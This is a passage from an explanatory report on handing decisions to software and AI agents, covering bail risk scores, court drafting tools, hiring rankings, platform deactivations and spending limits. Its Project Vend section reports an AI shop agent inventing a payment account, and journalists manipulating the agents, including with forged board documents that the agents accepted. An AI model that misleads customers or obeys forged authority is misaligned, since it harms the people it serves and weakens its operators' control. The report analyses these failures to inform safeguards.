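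The lender also gets better evidence from its decisions than a private bank does. After 10,000 automatic loans, it can compare expected with actual defaults and adjust the cut-off, although it still knows little about the people it refused. A private bank has fewer clients and may never learn whether a report left out an important company or an unexplained payment, so even a long record without scandals would be weak evidence that the agent could decide alone.

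Keeping the decision with people isn't enough to make the drafting agent safe. If faster drafting brings in more reports, compliance officers will have less time for each, and they may not notice when a well-written draft leaves out a source of income. The precautions for loan reviews apply here too. Officers could list a client's main sources of wealth from the original documents before they open the draft, and the bank could plant test reports that omit a material fact.

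## Courts, tribunals and arbitration

Courts also keep most decisions with people and let software advise or draft. The evidence on how well this works is unusually good, because researchers have compared judges who received a computed score with judges who did not.

### Risk scores at bail and sentencing

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person until trial, and on what conditions. The judge has to consider the risk that the person will not return to court and the risk that they will commit a crime before trial. Many courts give the judge a score for each risk. Some also use scores at sentencing, to help choose between prison and supervision in the community.

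Most of the scores are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, covering the person's age, current charge and criminal record. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violent crime. Each area uses its own table to turn the scores into a recommendation, such as release without payment. The table is local policy, and officials can change it without changing the predicted risk scores.

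A common measure of pretrial risk scores is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen released person who went on to offend had a higher score than one who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, so their scores rank about two in three pairs of this kind correctly.

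A score can also be fair by one measure and unfair by another. In 2016 journalists found that COMPAS, a commercial tool, wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant much the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A tool flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend. The tool has wrongly flagged 200 of the 500 people in the first group who did not reoffend (40%), but only 80 of the 700 in the second (11%). When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can equalise all such measures of fairness, so somebody has to choose which one matters most.

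### The limits set in *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to that rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a formula the tool's developer kept secret, and that the tool wrongly took his sex into account.

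In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores:

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone, or for how long.
- The score may not be the determining factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community.
- The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.
- The report containing the score must warn the judge about its weaknesses, including the secrecy of the formula and doubts about its treatment of minorities.

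Judges may still use a score for purposes such as diverting low-risk offenders from prison or setting the terms of supervision. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, predicts further litigation over secret scores.

The third limit is hard to enforce. A judge can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence, and an appeal court can't tell from them whether the score changed it. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice applied a more practical test by considering how often lenders' decisions followed the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive conditions before trial. Researchers have to compare many cases to find out whether scores change decisions.

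### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. According to The Intercept (2020), a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. The tool had recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but judges never came close to granting it at that rate.

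Stevenson argues in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that both supporters and critics of such tools had debated them with almost no evidence of their effects. Her own evidence comes from Kentucky, which introduced the scores as part of a wider reform, so comparing the years before and after can't fully separate the effect of the scores from that of the other changes.

Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off, whom the tool recommended for an alternative to prison or jail, with those just above it. The two groups were almost identical apart from the recommendation, so the recommendation probably caused any difference in their sentences. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage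 points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Judges paid attention to the tool, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion. Across all nonviolent offenders, some sentences became shorter and others longer, and total imprisonment did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, and *Judging Risk* found that judges varied widely in their use of the scores and were divided in their opinions of them.

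Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the tool, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who spares a high-risk 19-year-old from prison may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more, so the override is not necessarily an error.

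The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), keeps the main findings and describes the trade-off more directly. Strictly following the tool would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences.

### An experiment with the public

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how well people combine a score with their own judgment. They recruited 554 members of the US public online and showed each of them profiles of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and earned more for accurate estimates. A control group saw only the profiles, while the other participants also saw a score.

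People who saw the score made better estimates than those who didn't, but worse ones than the score alone. They would have earned more by copying the score. They also couldn't judge their own performance, since the more confident participants tended to be less accurate.

The score pulled participants' risk estimates upwards 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white defendants, and participants were 36.4% more likely to set their estimate above the score when the defendant was black. A score that treats two groups alike can therefore still lead to unequal decisions. However, the participants were not judges and had only a short profile of each defendant. Because of the selective labels problem, the profiles also covered only defendants whom a court had released.

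### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival and calculated Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see or influence the case numbers, so the two groups were alike.

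The early data cover 1,891 cases. Without the score, the judge released 705 of 943 people on a signed promise to return, compared with 705 of 948 with it. The rest had to deposit cash to get out.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same cases to compare the judge alone, the recommendation alone and the two together. Giving the judge the recommendation reduced disagreement with it from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, but did not change the judge's error rate.

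The PSA never decided cases alone, so the researchers had to work out how it would have performed. In 195 cases in the group without the printout, the judge released someone without cash bail when the PSA would have required it. Court records show what those people did next, so the researchers could count how often bail would have been needless. In 89 cases, the judge required cash bail and the PSA would not have. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released on a promise alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results.

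Even with this uncertainty, relying on the PSA alone would clearly have led to more needless demands for cash than the judge made. Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how much weight each kind of mistake is given. The judge was clearly better if a needless demand for cash counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. At lower ratios, the data were inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

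Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models. Unlike the model, the judge also saw the police officer's account of the arrest and heard the defence lawyer.

In the final results, published as *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the scores changed decisions modestly. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% were released on a promise when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The scores also had no measurable effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

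Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail also seemed to change few people's behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave if released on a promise but behave if they had to pay. Even a perfect score could therefore help the judge with only about 50 of every 1,000 people arrested.

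The Dane County trial can't settle the question for other counties. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated different judges on the trial's data to study how their biases would alter its estimates. The PSA's accuracy can also vary from place to place. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) tested it on local cases and recommended limiting the use of its score for missed court dates and monitoring how often people override it.

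### Why simulations promised more

The case for risk scores rests heavily on a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on bail cases in New York City and calculated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it could have cut either crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. Judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people whose latest offence was minor.

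The results look inconsistent until they are set out by who was deciding.

| Setting | People alone | Score alone | People with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, simulation | The baseline | Up to 24.7% less crime, or 41.9% less jailing | Not tested |
| Kentucky, bail | The baseline | Would have released many more people | More releases at first, then a decline |
| Virginia, sentencing | The baseline | Less imprisonment but harsher for the young, in a simulation | No clear change in imprisonment or reoffending |
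| Online experiment | Least accurate | Most accurate | In between |
| Dane County, bail | Same error rate as with the score | More needless cash bail | No measurable improvement |

The New York simulation replaced the judges, whereas the real programmes only advised them. In Dane County, showing the judge the PSA printout eliminated fewer than one in five of the judge's disagreements with the PSA. If following a good algorithm in every case would cut new crime by 24.7%, and advice achieves a fifth of that, the rate of new crime would fall from 27% to about 25.7%. A trial with 4,700 cases, roughly the size of the one in Dane County, can measure the difference only to within about 2.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss a drop that small.

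Kleinberg and colleagues used a complex model fitted to local data, whereas the PSA adds up a few points. Their simulation assumed that judges wanted only to prevent misconduct. That is reasonable for New York bail law, but even there judges may be reluctant to jail the young.

Later studies suggest that some judges should get more help than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one, by Ashesh Rambachan, which estimates that at least 20% of the New York judges made systematic errors in predicting risk. In another, by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, some judges who overrode an algorithm did better than it would have. They seemed to make good use of details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, while weaker judges gave weight to uninformative ones, such as an address in another state. A court could use such results to decide which judges' overrides to review, though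 this would be in tension with judicial independence.

### Reviewing default judgments

Software has done better at checking documents. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the other side without a hearing. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond. Court staff check up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each.

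*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* began with an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for companies that buy old debts. In 4% of them, a defect should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less. The audit also examined a random sample of 92 requests. The court had rejected none of them, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

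The researchers tested the assistant described earlier, which cites passages from the filings, with 66 law students. They trained the students for 80 minutes, then gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Only some of the students had the assistant. An asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Requirement | Correct without help | Correct with the assistant | Fewer errors | Time saved |
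|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 47%* | 34%* |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62%* | 30%* |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48%* | 31%* |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 60% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 57% | 30%* |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24%* |

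The biggest improvements came where students had to search many pages for one fact. Students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone on most requirements, though this could be chance. They still accepted some of its mistakes on points that unaided students got right.

For the person being sued, the important figure is how many bad claims the reviewer stops, but the evidence on this is limited because only 11 of the reviews involved a defect that should have prevented judgment. Unaided students caught eight and assisted students caught nine. Much of the overall gain came from students no longer rejecting valid claims, which helps the debt buyer. A bigger trial with the court's own staff would need many more defective cases, perhaps planted ones.

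The assistant saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or 90 seconds a case. At 30,000 cases a year, that would be about 750 hours, but staff who now spend only four minutes on a case may save less.

### Who signs the decision

In all the examples so far, a judge makes the decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, went further in November 2025 by launching an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises each side's case, lets the parties check the summary, and drafts a reasoned award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and signs it.

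The check by the parties is useful because they know their own case and have every reason to correct mistakes. But it comes before the reasoning, so it can't show whether the system applied the law properly. The AAA said it had trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators. It did not announce an error rate or how often arbitrators changed the drafts.

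That matters more in arbitration than in court, because the losing side has little chance to appeal. Under US federal law, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not for errors of fact or law. In 2025 a customer of the games company Valve asked a court to annul an award, alleging that the arbitrator had let ChatGPT write it. Such claimants try to bring the use of AI under the existing grounds by arguing that the parties had agreed to a human arbitrator. That argument would be harder for the AAA's parties to make, because they have agreed to the AI.

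| System | What the software does | Who signs | How a party can challenge the result | Evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US risk scores | Predicts misconduct | A judge | Ordinary review of bail or sentence | Many accuracy studies and a randomised trial |
| Los Angeles default assistant | Checks documents, in a study only | A judge would | Ask the court to set the judgment aside | A trial with law students |
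| AAA's AI arbitrator | Drafts the award | An arbitrator | Narrow grounds only | No error rate announced at launch |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia | Guides people through their options and forms | A tribunal member | Judicial review | User surveys, which don't measure accuracy |
| Automatic online conviction, England and Wales | Convicts and applies a fixed penalty | Nobody | Ask a magistrates' court to set it aside | Fixed rules, with nothing to predict |

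The Canadian tribunal has handled small claims and housing disputes online since the 2010s. Its software helps people settle, and a human decides if they can't. The English scheme, set out in a 2022 law, is the only one in the table that removes the human decision-maker. It covers minor offences that can't lead to prison, and applies only to people who plead guilty online and choose the automatic route. The defendant has admitted the offence and the law has fixed the penalty, so the software doesn't have to decide guilt or punishment.

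Estonia, often said to be building a "robot judge", denied it in 2022.

### Rules for judges who use generative AI

Courts have mostly responded to generative AI by reminding judges that they remain responsible for their decisions. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023, accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges are personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name. They generally don't have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so a party may never learn that AI was involved. Some judges disclose it anyway. In 2025 a British tax tribunal judge explained in a decision that AI had summarised the documents but that the judgment was the judge's own.

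Canada's Federal Court promised in 2023 not to use AI to make its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court ruled out replacing judges with AI, however far the technology advances. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says a human must make the final decision.

California courts that allow the use of generative AI were required to adopt a policy on it by December 2025. Staff must check the accuracy of AI output, and a court must disclose when a public document consists entirely of such output. A judge could therefore change a few sentences of an AI draft and publish it without a notice.

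Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, warned against delegating core judicial functions to AI. The same month, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors, which lawyers in the cases had found. The judges later explained that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI to help draft the orders, which were then issued before the usual checks. Both orders carried a judge's signature, which shows who was responsible but is poor evidence that the judge had checked the text.

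### Must judging stay human?

Some people would object to an automated judge even if it made fewer mistakes than a human judge. They believe a person facing prison is owed a hearing before someone who can understand them, be moved by what they say, and answer for the punishment. Judges also change the law by refusing to apply an old rule where it would be unjust. Software trained on past decisions could make courts more consistent but slower to notice when those decisions were wrong.

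A court can't collect the kind of track record that would justify letting software decide sentences, because nothing that happens later shows whether six years was the right sentence. By contrast, a bank can find out whether a borrower repaid, and a court that grants bail can find out whether the defendant returned for trial. A court could measure how often sentencing software agrees with judges, but judges disagree with one another.

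The opposing argument starts from the problems with courts today. Waiting months for a ruling on unpaid wages harms a worker even if the ruling is perfect. People give up when a lawyer costs more than their claim is worth. Outcomes also depend on luck. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases in which the result varied enormously with the judge, although courts assigned cases at random. They also describe research from the 1970s in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

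The argument for human judges is strongest where a judge listens, and it supports giving judges more time at least as much as it supports excluding software. It is weak for a debtor in Los Angeles whose case gets four minutes from a staff member. That debtor would probably gain more from a reliable check of the dates than from a human signature. The argument is weaker still for a business that has agreed to a quick decision on a construction invoice, provided that somebody publishes how often the decisions are wrong.

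Courts could also give software the power to stop a judgment but not to grant one. If the Los Angeles assistant couldn't find a required document, the request would be held for closer review, and a person would still have to approve every judgment against a debtor. At the audit's rate of 4%, about 1,200 of 30,000 requests a year have a defect that should end the case. If the assistant held up one in ten of the sound requests, staff would have to reread about 2,900 sound requests a year. The study's annotators needed 14 minutes a case, so rereading them would take about 680 hours, slightly less than the time the assistant might save on the rest.

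## Hiring, dismissal and company operations

Companies make many more decisions about people than courts do, usually without a hearing. Managers have authority over people when they shortlist applicants, schedule shifts, set pay or dismiss someone. They also have authority over resources when they spend money, set prices, sign contracts or grant access to computer systems.

A company can delegate decisions about resources or people to software, but the two kinds of mistake harm different parties. If an agent pays too much for printer paper, the company loses the money and can find the loss in its accounts. If software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant suffers most of the harm and the company may never find out. Spending limits and ordinary bookkeeping will contain many mistakes about resources, but an employer has to actively look for mistakes about people.

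### How a ranking becomes a rejection

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and invites eight people to interview. Under the employer's policy, recruiters make all hiring decisions, but no recruiter has considered the other 350 people. The software has advised on 50 applications and in effect rejected the rest, although nobody gave it authority to reject anyone.

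An explicit automatic rejection is easier to control than a ranking. If software rejects everyone without a driving licence, the employer can state the rule, test it and count the people it excludes. With a ranking, the cut-off is wherever the recruiter stops reading. On a busy day the recruiter might stop after 30 applications instead of 50, and the software has then in effect rejected another 20 people. The recruiter's override rate won't show this, because recruiters can't override the ranking of applications they never open.

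Reading fewer applications can also magnify a bias. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants are equally good, but software scores the older ones a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If scores follow a bell curve and recruiters read every application above the younger group's average, they read 500 from younger applicants and about 421 from older ones. If they read only applications at least 1.5 standard deviations above that average, they read about 67 and 45. With the same software, an older applicant's chance of having their application read falls from 84% of a younger applicant's to 67%.

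An employer can estimate how many good applicants recruiters miss by adding five random applications from below the cut-off to each list of 50, without showing their rank. After 100 jobs, recruiters will have read 500 of these random applications. If they want to interview 15, or 3%, then about ten of the 350 unread applicants for a typical job would have merited an interview, more than the eight who got one. With a sample of that size, the true number could be from six to 17.

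### Recruiters and recommendations at Jobindex

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 of these searches from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters used the list in 37,070 searches and skipped it in the other 21,695.

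Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of women and the share of men in the database whom recruiters or the software selected, then divided the women's share by the men's. A ratio of 1 means parity. If recruiters contacted eight of every 1,000 women and ten of every 1,000 men, the ratio would be 0.8.

| Source of the candidates | Ratio of women's selection rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, with no recruiter involved | 0.70 |
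| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| Their contacts from the list itself | 0.79 |
| Their contacts from later searches of their own | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list made it more balanced, but still less balanced than the group of candidates they found themselves. Recruiters' attention seemed to improve the balance. When they worked without the list, the ratio was 0.69 among the candidates whose summaries they saw and 0.81 among those they contacted. They saw a median of 84 CVs per job, about one in 2,000 of those in the database, so the search engine or the recommendation software had already excluded nearly everyone.

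The study doesn't prove that the list made recruiters fairer. Recruiters chose when to use it, based partly on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs where they used it may differ from the jobs where they didn't. The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, most of whom are men, even an unbiased recruiter would contact fewer women.

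Occupations varied widely around the average. In childcare, where women supplied 64% of the CVs, recruiters contacted women at 0.73 times the rate for men. In executive management, where men supplied 75% of the CVs, they contacted women at 1.39 times the rate for men. Jobindex doesn't usually learn whom employers hired, so the effect on hiring is unknown.

At Jobindex, the software's top recommendations were less skewed than its full list of 100, with a ratio of 0.70 compared with 0.64. An employer can't assume that bias gets worse toward the top of a list, and should measure it at the list length its recruiters read.

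The imbalance persisted even though Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned it from choices recruiters made when they could still see those details. In 2021 Jobindex also stopped asking new candidates for their gender, so the researchers had to infer it from first names. This worked well for gender but would be little use for disability. An employer that hides such data from recruiters still needs to store some of it separately to test whether its software treats people equally.

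### Human checkpoints at X0PA

X0PA, whose recruitment agents appear in IMDA's framework, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. Its software gives each candidate a matching score and explains the ranking. Recruiters can override the ranking, and their feedback may be used to adjust the system. X0PA also trains recruiters to expect certain mistakes. The agents can misread unusual career paths, for instance, and are less reliable for candidates with little work history. Interviewing agents may miss aspects of how a candidate communicates.

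That training helps only with applications that recruiters open. If the software misreads the career of someone who spent ten years at sea before becoming an accountant, it may rank that person 300th, where no recruiter will notice the mistake. X0PA could reduce this risk by sending a recruiter every application that the software flags as unusual, whatever its score.

The feedback has a similar gap, because recruiters see more of the candidates who ranked too high than of those who ranked too low, and so correct them far more often. Recruiters' corrections can also pass their own prejudices on to the system, so someone should test it again after each adjustment. The case study gives no figures on the quality of the shortlists or on how often recruiters override them.

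### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use recruiting software from Workday, a US company, and says that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The case could decide whether a company whose software ranks applicants shares responsibility for the rejections that follow.

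One of the tools disputed in *Mobley v. Workday* compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, and that its software can't reject an applicant without some involvement from the employer. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected these arguments as a reason to stop the case. Mobley claims that the software takes part in the decision, which the court called a broader idea than automatic rejection.

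The order let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have, but it did not find that the software discriminates. In March 2026, the judge also confirmed that job applicants can sue under federal age discrimination law over disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it (HR Dive, 2026). Workday says its AI tools are not trained to use or identify age, race or disability. This only partly answers a claim of disparate impact, because other details can reveal those traits. A graduation date suggests a person's age, and the plaintiffs allege that gaps in employment can reflect illness. According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, the judge later also allowed claims under California law.

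The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes that could include millions of people. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse, and to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer decides whether to switch on the tools and whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the tools scored most of the 15,000 people. Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed tool and nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

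That last comparison shows little either way. When 400 people apply for one job, almost all of them are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. A better test would compare interview rates by age at similar employers with and without the tool. If employers without it interviewed 8% of older applicants and 10% of younger ones, while those with it interviewed 5% and 10%, the tool would look responsible for the wider gap. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case don't include it.

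An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording, for each application, which tools were on, what grade they gave and whether anyone opened the file. Those records would help both applicants and the employer show whether software had caused a rejection.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Software can also cause people to lose work they already have. Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers in the UK and Portugal after its software detected possible fraud. The drivers argued that these were solely automated decisions, which the GDPR restricts. Uber replied that a specialist team had investigated each case. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber said that deactivation required two members of the team to agree, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

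In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, in one of three linked judgments on Uber and its rival Ola. It held that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, one of whose members advised the drivers' lawyer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary adds that the reviewers worked in Kraków and that nobody had spoken to the drivers. Uber could not cite any case in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

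On paper, two people who must agree look like a strong safeguard, but a company also needs records to show that they really investigate.

The judgments also covered less drastic decisions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and estimating the probability of fraud could count as automated decisions. Drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind these decisions, and the court refused to let the companies withhold it as a trade secret. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

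A platform should hear from drivers its software flags for fraud, because many of them may be innocent. Suppose 500 of 50,000 drivers commit fraud, and the software flags 80% of them and only 1% of the honest drivers. It would flag 400 drivers correctly and 495 wrongly, so more than half of those flagged would be innocent. Talking to each of the 895 for half an hour would take about 448 hours, or three weeks for five employees who each spend six hours a day on it. In the meantime, the platform could suspend large payments and let the drivers keep working.

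### The EU Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, regulates companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees. Software may allocate jobs and calculate pay, but a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account or contract, or any other decision that would harm them as much.

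Workers can demand several things:

- They can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and talk to a contact person about it.
- They must receive written reasons if the platform restricts, suspends or closes their account, refuses to pay them or changes their contractual status. The reasons must arrive no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- They can ask the platform to review such a decision. It must reply in writing within two weeks, with enough detail to justify its answer.
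- If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

The people who oversee the system must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. That protection matters for a reviewer whose manager wants fraud cases closed quickly. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. It may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations.

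The requirement that a person make the decision doesn't specify how carefully they must review the case. A platform could copy Uber's use of two human reviewers and claim to comply. Written reasons make a token review easier to spot. If 300 drivers receive the same sentence about "irregular activity", the reviewers probably didn't examine each case individually.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government misses the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though the GDPR still applies. A platform that operates in several countries therefore has to check the law in each. The directive doesn't cover ordinary employers, so if a warehouse uses software to choose which of its own staff to dismiss, the GDPR, the AI Act and national employment law apply instead.

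### Limits on spending, contracts and access

Authority over resources is easier to put into numbers. For example, an agent that buys a company's office supplies can be allowed to spend up to $200 an order and $2,000 a month on its own. Beyond those limits, the office manager must approve orders of up to $1,000, and the finance director must approve anything larger. The agent can buy only from approved suppliers, and it has no access to the screen where staff add a supplier or change a bank account number.

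The cap has to cover the full amount the company commits to spend. A software subscription at $150 a month is under the $200 limit, but a three-year contract for it would commit the company to $5,400. Discounts and refunds also need caps, because they cost the company money without appearing as purchases.

Approval rules should distinguish between actions that look alike. Tencent's coding agent lets a developer permanently approve a type of command, such as one that downloads documentation. If a later command starts the same way but also tries to write an unexpected file, the agent asks for approval again. Similarly, a purchasing agent could be allowed to repeat last month's paper order without asking, but be required to get approval if the delivery address has changed.

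Each agent also needs an owner. Without one, an agent could keep ordering supplies that nobody needs after the employee who set it up leaves the company. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity, linking it to a responsible person or department, and listing it in a central register with its permissions. The logs should show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user.

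PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is responsible for whether the company should use the agent for this purpose and whether people oversee it properly. A risk team advises on controls, the developers watch for changes to the model, and the employee who uses a draft must check it. This is sensible as long as one person can still switch the agent off, because each of the four parties might otherwise assume that another will do it.

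Limits should also depend on who can influence the agent. Stability Solutions, a data company in the US and Singapore, runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. It gives its first agent that talks to outsiders a separate, restricted set of data, and employees check their messages before the agent receives them. The company expects to drop this check as the agent improves, but it should first decide what evidence of improvement would be enough.

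Agents can also work against each other. IMDA gives the example of a customer service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. The first agent could promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks. The company can prevent this by capping the first agent's refunds at the second agent's threshold.

### Project Vend

In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers and asked people at Andon Labs to restock the fridge. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800.

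The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it made poor commercial decisions. It failed to pursue an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. A price floor set at each item's cost and enforced by the checkout system would have stopped the sales at a loss, while a limit on purchases would have done little to prevent most of these mistakes.

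Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, with newer models and shops in more cities. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare, and Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to these procedures.

It had more doubts about adding a second agent to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A company that limits discounts should therefore cap the total value an agent can give away in any form. It should also be wary of having similar models approve each other's requests, since the approver may be lenient for the same reasons as the agent making the request.

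In a trial in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked the agent into giving its stock away, and the shop lost more than $1,000. The agent also agreed to buy a PlayStation. After Andon Labs added a chief executive agent, a reporter forged board documents suspending the new agent's power to approve decisions. The agents accepted them, and everything became free again.

Models have improved greatly since these trials, so the losses are a poor guide to how well an agent would run a shop now. The forged documents show a weakness in the arrangement as well as in the models, because a message in a chat could change who had authority over prices. If the checkout system had accepted such changes only from a named manager's account, the forgery would have had no effect, even if the agents believed it.

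### How much oversight managers say they want

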